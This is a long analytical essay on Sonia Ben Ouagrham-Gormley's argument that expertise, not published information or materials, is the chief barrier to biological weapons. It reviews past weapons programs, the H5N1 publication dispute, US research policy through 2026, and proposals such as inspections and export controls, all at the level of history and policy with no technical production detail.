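# Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on preventing biological weapons: targeting expertise rather than information

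## Past weapons programs and the case for expertise as the barrier, to 2014

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University in Virginia, argues that expertise is the main obstacle to making biological weapons and that prevention should start there. She says governments should try to disrupt how a weapons program builds up skill and how its managers organize skilled people. She would keep existing controls on dangerous materials, but she thinks they don't address the hardest part of the work, and she opposes restricting scientific publications.

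Biological weapons use microorganisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans them but has no formal system for verifying that members comply.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley earned her doctorate in development economics in Paris and speaks Russian. According to her George Mason University profile, she also spent two years in Almaty, Kazakhstan, as research director of the local office of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and was founding editor of a monthly journal on export controls, the rules that require a license to send sensitive goods or know-how abroad. She set out her argument in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an article in the journal *International Security*, and at length in a book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Together they cover the weapons programs of the Soviet Union, the United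 States, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Much of the evidence is oral history. Between 2008 and 2012, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and checked their accounts of the two large programs against archives. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview from January 2024, she said that she and a colleague had also talked to technicians, managers and administrators to learn what the work depended on. She recalled asking a Russian scientist, soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. She then had him go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know or another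 specialist it would have to find. By the end he was no longer sure it was simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

An interviewer who asks about every step will hear about difficulties, so this evidence is not neutral, but it fits the idea that skilled people stop noticing how much they know.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and send, such as papers, protocols and designs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. Following the sociologist of science Harry Collins, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, but only after people have worked side by side and noticed it. The rest cannot be put into words, and newcomers learn it through long collaboration. For instance, biologists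 say that cells "look happy", and what they mean depends on the cells and the experiment.

Communal knowledge is knowledge that a team holds collectively and no member has in full. A weapons program depends on it because research, production, testing and weaponization each need different specialists. When the team breaks up, its communal knowledge is lost, and individual skills fade without practice. In a roundtable by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), the historian Alex Spelling highlights an example from the book. In the early 2000s, the US government tried to resume making a material for Trident missile warheads, but specialists had since retired, and the effort ran into technical problems and rising costs.

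Other scholars of science share this view of laboratory work. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, write that the importance of tacit knowledge is obvious in their field but nearly absent from policy. They checked six influential reports and found the term in none of them. However, they rely on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her collaborator Kathleen Vogel for evidence about the weapons programs, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about what happened in Soviet or Iraqi laboratories.

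### The nuclear comparison

In her view, most biological threat assessments use a method designed for nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the technology for making either is expensive, specialized and conspicuous. An analyst who tracks materials and equipment can therefore learn a good deal about how far a country has progressed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the barrier to biological weapons is less in obtaining materials than in the years of practice it takes to keep a living agent stable and predictable through every stage. Organisms change, and they react to their surroundings and to handling. Skill with one agent also transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with its first choice and switches to a second more or less starts over. Judging by materials alone makes the weapons look easy to produce, because microorganisms occur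 in nature and ordinary laboratories use much of the same equipment.

Nuclear programs need tacit knowledge too. In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cited interviews from the 1990s in which American weapons scientists estimated that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. Biological programs don't face the material barrier that nuclear programs do, but their knowledge barrier is higher because their material is alive and comes in so many kinds.

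Past intelligence failures give her argument some support. In her 2024 essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, she recalls that Allied analysts in the Second World War credited Germany with a biological weapons program it never had, and that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist. But neither is a clear example of the nuclear method failing. The error over Iraq owed a lot to an unreliable defector. The Allied analysts had reasoned from Germany's many skilled biologists, which is closer to counting experts than to counting materials, though she would say that civilian biologists were the wrong experts to count. And by her own account, American estimates of the Soviet program were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

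### Moving a weapon from one site to another

The Soviet program's experience with anthrax suggests that documents alone do not carry the knowledge needed to make a weapon, even between two laboratories of the same program. The program transferred its anthrax weapon to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* lists among the leading facilities of Biopreparat, an organization funded by the Defense Ministry under a civilian agency. The staff at Stepnogorsk received extensive documents and samples, but by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account they failed until members of the original team came to work with them. The transfer took about five years in all, and the final product differed from the original.

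Her 2024 essay describes a similar case involving smallpox in more detail. Vector, a facility near Novosibirsk, had a smallpox expert as its director and experienced virologists from the local university on its staff. They were ordered to develop a production process for the Soviet smallpox weapon but could not do so until the scientists who had designed the weapon, at a facility in Zagorsk, trained them on site. Even then, they needed five years, because they had to learn practices specific to weapons work and adapt a procedure designed for a smaller scale. After four years, the new process still yielded less than the old one.

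The American program had no such teachers. It recruited from leading universities, and its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about twenty years, from 1942 to 1965, to learn to work with their agents.

The evidence is fairly strong that documents and general expertise were not enough, even for well-qualified people with state support. It is less clear how much of the five years was due to tacit knowledge, since any difficult industrial project meets delays and nobody knows how long Vector would have taken alone. The transfers did eventually work, because the Soviet state could send experienced people to teach the others. A government that already has weapons experts can therefore overcome this barrier, but one without them is in a much worse position, which is why the later movements of former weapons scientists matter so much to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

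### Five programs compared

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives these figures in the book:

| Program | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Bombs with several classical agents; work on engineered pathogens, the main aim of the last two decades, stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years, to 1969 | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs with half a dozen agents; no missiles to deliver them |
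| Iraq | About 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years alone | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Results do not rise in proportion to spending. The Soviet Union started twenty years before the United States, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same results. Iraq bought equipment for tasks in which it had no specialist, and some of that equipment was useless until a specialist joined or was never useful.

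She looks for the causes of such differences in conditions inside a program (its structure, management and staff working relations) and outside it (political priority, money, location and foreign help). These conditions matter in combination, and the most important is integration, meaning that the program's people, stages and equipment work together.

### Why secrecy harms learning

Tacit knowledge passes between people who meet, but organizers of a covert program keep people apart. They divide the work into compartments so that no one can reveal much, and as a result lessons learned in one laboratory never reach the next. Soviet authorities decided against links between facilities to preserve secrecy, and had difficulty when one facility had to produce in quantity what another had developed.

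Fear also hindered weapons programs. In *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Nolan (2016) describes KGB officers reporting on scientists' progress, scientists falsifying results to protect themselves or the program, and others following orders they knew would lead to failure. Iraq's rulers pushed out professional scientists in favor of loyal members of the Ba'ath Party. Aum Shinrikyo lost skills when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

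The most useful evidence comes from changes within one country, because the Soviet Union and Iraq differed in far more than secrecy. Nolan reports that Soviet results improved when the government eased restrictions and let scientists communicate more openly. The American program was heavily classified in its early years and had much the same troubles then as the Soviet program had later. It afterwards let its scientists mix with academics and outsiders. The Soviet episodes are only suggestive, because the government relaxed the rules when it badly wanted a result and presumably also gave the work more attention.

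Secrecy and interference are two of several ways a weapons program can go wrong. The American program was open, but about a dozen agencies shared the decisions and disagreed about its aims, and it had low priority. South Africa's political and military leaders did not interfere in their program, and its director, Wouter Basson, used the freedom to enrich himself.

### Hymans's objections and her reply

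Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has made a similar argument about nuclear programs, offers the sharpest criticism in the 2016 roundtable. He admires the book and agrees that biological weapons are hard to make, but he objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never says what would count as success. Scholars of nuclear weapons can use the date of a country's first test. Without a similar marker, a reader cannot tell which biological weapons the barriers block.

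She replied that a footnote gives a definition, and conceded that it belonged in the main text. An "effective working weapon" is one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, rather than contaminate a small area. By that definition the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, although their militaries were dissatisfied with the results, and the other three failed. She excludes the followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984, because they meant to cause local harm with a crude method. South Africa counts as a failure, though Hymans points out that its program did its main job of equipping assassins.

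The 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk is harder to reconcile with Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility and killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Hymans writes that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the town. Yet according to Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the Soviet Union began large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s. Hymans infers that mass death may be easier to cause than a military weapon is to build, because a mass murderer doesn't need the precise targeting, predictable effects and safety for troops that an army does.

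Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Sverdlovsk was an accident, that the agent was still under development, and that its production process was not complete until the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk. She is right that an agent alone is not a weapon, but this doesn't really address the worry. If an unfinished product can kill on that scale by accident, a disaster requires less progress toward a working weapon than the program histories suggest. However, the leak came from a large state facility with decades of experience, so it is weak evidence of what a small group without that experience could do.

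Hymans also asks how the Soviet program achieved anything if, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes, its structure was "the complete opposite of what is required to use knowledge efficiently". She answers briefly in the book that the country already had a long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests another explanation, that the program's size and fragmentation, which she treats as handicaps, may have let Soviet scientists escape Moscow's control, while scientists in Iraq's small program could not escape Saddam Hussein's.

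She rejected this, arguing that the KGB, the Communist Party and the state trade unions had people in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa shows scientists left alone do not necessarily do good work. She credited the Soviet successes to certain facility directors and political figures who overcame the system's effects, though fragmentation then kept their advances from spreading. This seems to concede part of Hymans's point, since directors who work around the system have some autonomy in practice. It also makes her theory harder to refute, because she can attribute a badly organized program's failures to its organization and its successes to exceptional individuals.

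### What five cases can show

Five cases are enough to refute the claim that materials, documents and money guarantee a working weapon. Iraq had all three for two decades and did not produce one.

The barriers are harder to rank. The two programs that succeeded were also by far the richest and employed the most experienced scientists, so comparing the cases cannot cleanly separate the effect of expertise from that of resources. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer in the roundtable, had hoped for a table scoring all five programs on each of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's variables, as a first step toward working out which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient. She answered that the variables interact too much and that a table might oversimplify. That may be true, but readers are left to judge for themselves how much expertise, management and money each mattered.

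If American scientists with ample support needed about twenty years to learn their trade, then we also cannot tell whether the programs of Aum Shinrikyo and South Africa, which failed for six and twelve years respectively, were incapable of succeeding or only needed more time.

The sample is also small and probably skewed. The introduction to the collection by Bertherat and colleagues cites a study that found 23 countries with actual or likely biological weapons programs since 1915. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines four of them and one terrorist group, which she describes as having the money and stability to operate more like a state. Outsiders eventually learned about all five programs in detail, so the sample could not include any program that stayed hidden, whether or not it worked.

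All five programs had also ended by the mid-1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects new technologies to create new problems that also require expertise, but the historical cases cannot test that. Marris and colleagues quote analysts who instead expect synthetic biology, the attempt to make organisms easier to engineer, to reduce the need for expertise. The analysts write that its agenda includes "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge in bioengineering".

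## The dispute over publishing dual-use research, from 2011

Because documents alone were not enough in the Soviet transfers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks published papers are less dangerous than many security officials fear. The best test of her view is a dispute over publishing two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Both were dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm.

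### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 was often fatal in humans but did not spread reliably between them, and the result suggested that it might start to. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The US government had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

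The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had set up in 2004 to advise on preventing the misuse of research. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board reviewed them in October and announced its decision in December. It wanted the journals to publish the findings without the details of the methods, which selected researchers could obtain separately. The US health department agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented, and quotes the board's fear that someone could use the knowledge to cause a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. Yet in 2005 the board had quickly supported publishing a reconstruction of the 1918 virus, without much public debate.

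In January 2012, flu researchers also announced that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the pause ended up lasting a year.

The board reversed its decision after six months, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye recount in *Restricted Science* (2014), and both journals published the research in 2012. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had told Fouchier that he needed an export license to publish, citing a European regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This treated his manuscript much like an export of sensitive equipment. The Dutch demand was legally binding, unlike the American board's advice, which the journals were free to reject. It delayed the paper, but Fouchier got the license.

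The episode did not settle how governments should handle such research. In August 2014, a retired Arizona appeals judge wrote in the commentary *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on oversight (Ehrlich 2014).

### Why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes restrictions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her colleague Shannon Fye think almost everyone in the dispute ignored the most important question, which is whether someone with bad intentions could repeat the experiments using only the published papers. They doubt it, because a methods section gives only an overview, and authors rarely say what went wrong or how long they took to fix it.

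Their best example comes from the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose scientists reported in 2010 that they had created a self-replicating bacterial cell. The 2010 paper has two sentences about difficulties with one stage of the work. When Fye interviewed the scientists, they described two years of failure at that stage, during which the researcher in charge of it asked to move to another project. A colleague who later worked beside her with the same materials had 20 successes, compared with her 2,000 or so. Six years after publishing a protocol in 2007, the team still could not make it work with a different organism.

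The poliovirus case is closer to the fears about H5N1. When virologists in New York published their synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, critics worried that the paper gave terrorists a blueprint. Kathleen Vogel found in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that the synthesis depended on skills and routines particular to that laboratory. A researcher who had spent six years there could not repeat his work at his home laboratory in Belgium.

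These cases are good evidence that a paper alone is not enough to reproduce an experiment. They are less informative about how long a determined team would need, since one researcher's failure in Belgium doesn't show what a second or third attempt would have achieved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also point out that the drug company Amgen failed to reproduce 89% of the findings from 53 major cancer papers. That is weaker evidence, because some of those findings were probably false, and skill can't reproduce a false result. Two teams also reached the H5N1 result independently, so the necessary skill was not very rare among leading flu laboratories.

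They add that even a group that repeated a laboratory result would still be far from having a weapon. One Soviet project to engineer a more dangerous bacterium took twenty years and teams at three institutes. However, much of this history concerns the problems of producing an agent in bulk and delivering it over a target. The board was worried about a contagious virus, for which the old weapons programs are a poorer guide.

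In chapter 7 of her 2014 book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further, arguing that restricting publication works against nonproliferation. Health authorities may lack information they need to prepare for or respond to an outbreak. Foreign governments may suspect that the United States is keeping the data for military use. Restrictions also reinforce the belief that papers and new technologies are all a group needs to make a biological weapon. In the article, she and Fye warn that scientists may start to avoid American funding in case the government blocks their work. They note that Fouchier made a point of saying, in the acknowledgments of a follow-up study in the journal *Cell*, that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not funded it.

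This part of her case has the least support. Fouchier's acknowledgment fits her explanation but doesn't prove it, and the article names no government that grew more suspicious because of the H5N1 request. The board had also tried to limit the harm to public health by letting selected researchers see the details, although someone would have had to decide which researchers worldwide qualified.

She accepts review of dual-use research, but she and Fye want the board to interview the scientists and technicians who did the laboratory work, visit the laboratory, and include a reviewer with hands-on experience of the organism. In the H5N1 case, the board interviewed the lead authors and outside flu experts, but not the people who did the laboratory work. Important facts about how difficult the experiments were came out only after the board had made its recommendation, and because of the public dispute.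 In their article, they object to "unnecessary" restrictions, so they could accept one if a better review found that a paper really would help someone cause harm. The book's position is harder to reconcile with any restriction.

### The case for withholding details

Most of her evidence is about the limits of what people without the skills can do with a paper. But she also explains in her book that people absorb new knowledge more easily when they can connect it to what they already know. Experts therefore gain the most from a paper, and even an incomplete account could spare them some failed attempts. This makes a state program with experienced scientists a more serious concern here than a novice.

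A paper also shows that something is possible, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has remarked that scientists persist once they know a result is achievable. This is a concession to those who would restrict publication, because people acquire tacit knowledge by persisting through repeated failure. But it gives little support to the board's proposal, which was to remove the methods and publish the findings. Fouchier had already announced his findings in Malta. To keep the possibility secret, a government would have to step in before the experiment, or at least before anyone talks about it.

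Publication also can't be undone, whereas a government that withholds a detail can still release it ten years later if the danger turns out to be small. A paper that hardly anyone can use today will still be available if the necessary skills become common, or if new technology lets less skilled people do what once took experts (de-skilling).

One reader who published notes on the book recommends it as a corrective to the idea that biological weapons are easy to make, but disagrees with it on two main points. The reader rejects its opposition to publication restrictions and doubts its optimism that progress in biotechnology won't drastically erode the barriers to making these weapons. The second disagreement supports the first, because papers that pose little risk while the barriers are high could become dangerous if they fall.

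*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a 2018 article that uses H5N1 as one of its cases, defends a more selective kind of restriction. It recommends judging the danger of new information before scientists do the work, and comparing how much the information would help people who mean harm with how much it would help everyone else. Scientists could then disclose it in whatever way gives those who mean harm the least advantage. This is compatible with much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says about skill. An assessor who takes tacit knowledge seriously would clear most papers, and would hold back details only where they were the main thing a capable reader lacked.

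Her evidence therefore makes a strong case against broad limits on publishing, which would burden much useful research to withhold information that few people could exploit. It is less convincing against withholding a few details of a rare experiment whose misuse could start a pandemic, because even a little help to an expert might matter then, and she has not shown that the help is negligible.

### US rules on experiments and on papers

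Since the H5N1 dispute, US policy has mostly dealt with which experiments the government will fund and how institutions must oversee them, rather than with what scientists may publish. An experiment can be dangerous because a pathogen might escape, even if nobody could repeat the work from a paper, and withholding the paper would not prevent that. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about incomplete documents does not apply to accidents.

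In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It merged and replaced policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017, according to an NIH notice. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

The 2024 policy did not last long. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, in which he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Gain-of-function research, in this sense, alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or contagious. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and said it intended to suspend funding for projects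 already under way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 rules with a Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and for life sciences research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions and individuals of concern. If a project only might produce a dangerous result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational research unless an entity of concern is involved. It covers federally funded work, but a working group will consider extending controls to private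 research.

The provisions on publishing are much milder. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" more stringent review than usual, but the policy requires neither.

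Funding conditions still give the government some influence over papers. A project that goes through the independent review must have a plan for reducing its risks. The United States Government's list of possible safeguards includes telling journal publishers before submission and "other information sharing management". A scientist who accepts the grant has to follow the plan. An agency could therefore settle, before the experiment begins, how a team will share its results. This would avoid a repeat of 2011, when officials tried to withhold details of work that was finished and already public knowledge. The policy also leaves existing export controls in force.

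By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory, the funding bans come closer than redacting a paper does to addressing the real barrier to biological weapons, which is expertise. Scientists who never perform an experiment don't gain the skills it teaches, and a ban on work with certain foreign partners reduces the personal contact through which skills spread. But the bans also take that practice away from researchers who work on vaccines and outbreaks. In ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the broadly defined categories of research would impede the country's ability to respond to infectious disease. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely.

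Some supporters of tighter rules are also uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy could be implemented in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Much depends on guidance that the agencies had 120 days to write, a deadline that passed in mid-November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, includes no such guidance from NIH. According to the list, the research that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous is still on hold.

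## Policies aimed at expertise and program management, from 2013

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to make it harder for a weapons program to learn, and to convince anyone thinking of starting one that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. She calls this dissuasion and prefers it to restricting papers. She set it out in a 2013 article, *Dissuading Biological Weapons Proliferation*, and developed it in the last chapter of her 2014 book. The article's abstract, which appears in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, lists her remedies. She would change how officials describe the threat, make more use of the BWC, keep people from acquiring tacit weapons skills, and make developing or using biological weapons a crime against humanity.

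Some of these measures work by persuasion and others by disruption. A determined group can ignore a discouraging message, but losing the only person who knows how to run its equipment would still hinder it.

### Dissuasion and deterrence by denial

The main alternative to dissuasion is deterrence by denial, or discouraging an attack by showing that defenses would make it fail. In her 2024 essay for the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that denial is based on the assumption that the enemy already has the weapon, whereas dissuasion is meant to stop anyone from building it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, launched the collection at a BWC meeting in Geneva that December, according to Schar School's *Are We Fighting the Wrong Battle in the War of Bioweapons?* (2024).

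She thinks a credible defense against biological weapons would need five things:

- surveillance that quickly detects and identifies an agent
- a public health system that can handle a long emergency
- drug companies that can adapt quickly to whatever agent the attacker used
- coordination at every level of government
- a public that cooperates

In her view, COVID-19 showed that the United States did not meet these conditions, although a vaccine arrived in record time. Unlike missile defense, which depends on one government department, biodefense depends on federal agencies, states, cities and ordinary people, and an enemy can exploit a failure by any of them.

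She also criticizes the results of US biodefense spending, which her book puts at more than $60 billion since 2001. By her account, the BioShield program had produced no new vaccines after a decade. BioWatch, a network of air sensors in major cities, kept raising false alarms, and staff had to remove its filters by hand and take them to a laboratory. In 2024 she wrote that BioWatch still had these problems.

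Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also worries that foreign governments will mistake biodefense for weapons work, especially if the Pentagon runs it. Russia has spent years spreading false claims about American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states. She would still improve preparedness, but for public health and under a civilian agency.

American defense writers see the same weaknesses but draw a different conclusion. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls deterring a major biological attack an urgent priority. It finds that the government is struggling to keep up with what deterrence requires and has no overall strategy. It favors stronger capabilities across the whole government.

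Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't really answer one good argument for defenses, that they work even if nobody has found the program. A vaccine stockpile may help against an undetected weapon, an accident or a natural outbreak, while several of her own measures require a government to know whom it is trying to disrupt.

The two strategies also overlap more than she suggests. Her book defined dissuasion as raising the costs of the weapons or reducing their benefits, and even an imperfect defense reduces the benefits. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should run biodefense and what officials should say about it. She is probably right that they shouldn't claim to be ready when they aren't, since the American response to COVID-19 would make such claims hard to believe. But she names no country that started a weapons program because of American biodefense. Her closest example is the American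 program itself, which began partly out of fear of an imagined German one, but the Americans made that mistake by counting Germany's biologists, not by looking at its defenses.

### Talk of easy weapons

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks officials who warn that biological weapons are easy to make are advertising them. Her main evidence is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda. He wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they could be made with simple, available materials. She recommends that officials instead stress that the weapons take years to develop, often fail, and behave unpredictably even when they work.

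The memo is good evidence that warnings can attract interest, but much weaker evidence that they bring anyone closer to a weapon, because by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own account al-Qaeda never got past exploring the idea and never set up a laboratory. According to Philip Egert's review in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that Americans described the weapons as easy in order to lure terrorists into pursuing them.

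Alexander Montgomery suggests in the same roundtable that luring them might not be a bad idea. If the weapons are so difficult to develop, governments could let proliferators waste their effort on them rather than turn to something more efficient. The attempt would also reveal their intentions. He cites a precedent from the late 1970s, when the United States let lasers be shipped to Iran, then under the Shah. American officials knew that Iran was looking into enriching uranium with lasers, but had concluded that the technology wouldn't work.

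Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that biological weapons are banned and that ignoring a program would amount to encouraging it. The American and Soviet programs also proved that the weapons are possible to make, though difficult. Leaving a program alone gives its staff the stable, continuous working conditions they need to learn. To know that a program was hopeless, the United States would need much better intelligence than it has usually had.

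I would put the balance this way: her reply is convincing about states, which can keep trying for decades.

The argument is less convincing for small terrorist groups. Egert points out that such groups can kill many people sooner and more reliably with explosives, so a group that gives up on a biological weapon it would never have finished might do more harm another way.

Publicizing why past programs failed also has a drawback, since a manager could learn from it what to fix. But much of the fix is to let scientists talk freely, which a covert program can hardly do without risking its secrecy.

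### Export controls

In her 2014 book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls export controls essential and says they should continue, along with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. But she complains that these policies focus on materials, which are not the key barrier.

She gives export controls a larger role in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, 2026). A covert program that can't order openly has to buy from several sources, and what it gets may not fit together or suit the task. Its staff must then experiment to make everything work, which exposes gaps in their knowledge and can delay or stop the program. She therefore wants more aid for countries with weak controls or none, through the State Department's EXBS program and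 projects under Resolution 1540.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has always wanted to keep the controls, but she now values them because they disrupt integration. Her book had already said that integration affects whether a project succeeds, and that a change of supplier can derail an experiment. The 2026 argument therefore extends her theory, though it brings her closer to the officials she had criticized for concentrating on materials. It also implies that a control can be useful even when a program gets around it, if the program ends up with worse equipment.

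The article gives no example of a program that export controls slowed in this way. Iraq is not a good example, because it received help from many countries and its problem was often that nobody could use what it had bought. Extra experiments also teach the people who do them, so a program that survives the delay may end up more skilled.

Export controls cover know-how as well as goods. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that the growth of biotechnology has increased the number of transfers subject to controls, particularly of software and technology. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about tacit knowledge, controls on know-how matter most when they reach in-person training and technical help. The Dutch demand that Fouchier get a license for his manuscript applied to explicit knowledge, which by her theory matters much less. But a licensing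 office can check a document far more easily than what one scientist shows another at the bench.

### Inspections that catch no one

In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the BWC. One reason was that legitimate and forbidden work look so similar that inspectors could not verify compliance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this reasoning overlooks much of the value of inspections, which can slow a program even if they never detect it.

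Managers who expect an inspection may stop work, move equipment, and destroy documents or some of their stock. Living agents may not survive the move. Scientists often adjust a procedure without writing the change down, and they can lose track of it during the disruption. If the interruption lasts long enough, the team permanently loses some of its knowledge. Fear of inspectors also encourages managers to scatter the work across hidden sites, where people learn less from one another. In her 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the cases of Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo suggest that the threat of an inspection or police activity can interrupt a program.

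She prefers as a model the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly inspects civilian chemical plants. Its critics say it pays too much attention to former weapons facilities, so she would have BWC inspectors give equal attention to civilian and biodefense laboratories.

This is a good answer to the argument that imperfect inspections are useless. But the threat of inspection only works if inspectors might plausibly visit the right building, and the people running a program at a secret site may not worry much about visits to declared ones. A government that passes an inspection can also use the result to reassure its neighbors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that the BWC has made programs harder to detect by driving them underground, but thinks secrecy damages their work enough to make up for this. Relying on that is risky for countries whose intelligence services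 have so often been wrong.

Governments have not adopted her proposal. On December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a BWC working group in Geneva that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Some officials and analysts have suggested using AI to support verification, but Smith and colleagues call these ideas largely untested and sometimes politically contentious.

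Her ideas have had some influence at the BWC. In 2015 the US delegation submitted a paper on tacit knowledge that cited her research. At the same meeting, Switzerland proposed a scientific committee. She wanted it to include people who use the technologies and scholars who study how scientists work, as well as technical experts.

### Disrupting teams and prosecuting individuals

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also proposes more direct interference in the last chapter of her book. Police or military activity nearby could force a program to keep moving or hiding. Sabotaging production equipment could ruin a batch and halt the learning that comes from making it. Forcing changes in a team would separate people who had taken a long time to learn to work together, and newcomers would lack their communal knowledge. Governments could also exploit managers' fear of an informer so that the managers stop their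 scientists from talking to each other.

These measures follow closely from her theory, but they depend on knowing where a program is and what it is doing. The United States was wrong about Iraq's mobile laboratories, and sabotage based on similar evidence could wreck a vaccine plant. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Alex Spelling thinks her suggestions would be very hard to carry out and measure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded by asking whether the same is true of all nonproliferation policies. To some extent it is, but export controls and routine inspections can hinder a program that nobody has identified, and they do less damage when the suspicion is wrong.

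Making it a crime against humanity to contribute to a weapons program might lead some scientists to refuse to join, and each refusal would weaken a program short of expertise. Resolution 1540 already requires countries to outlaw weapons work by terrorists, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the laws and their enforcement vary, and that the UN committee responsible for the resolution has no mandate to evaluate them.

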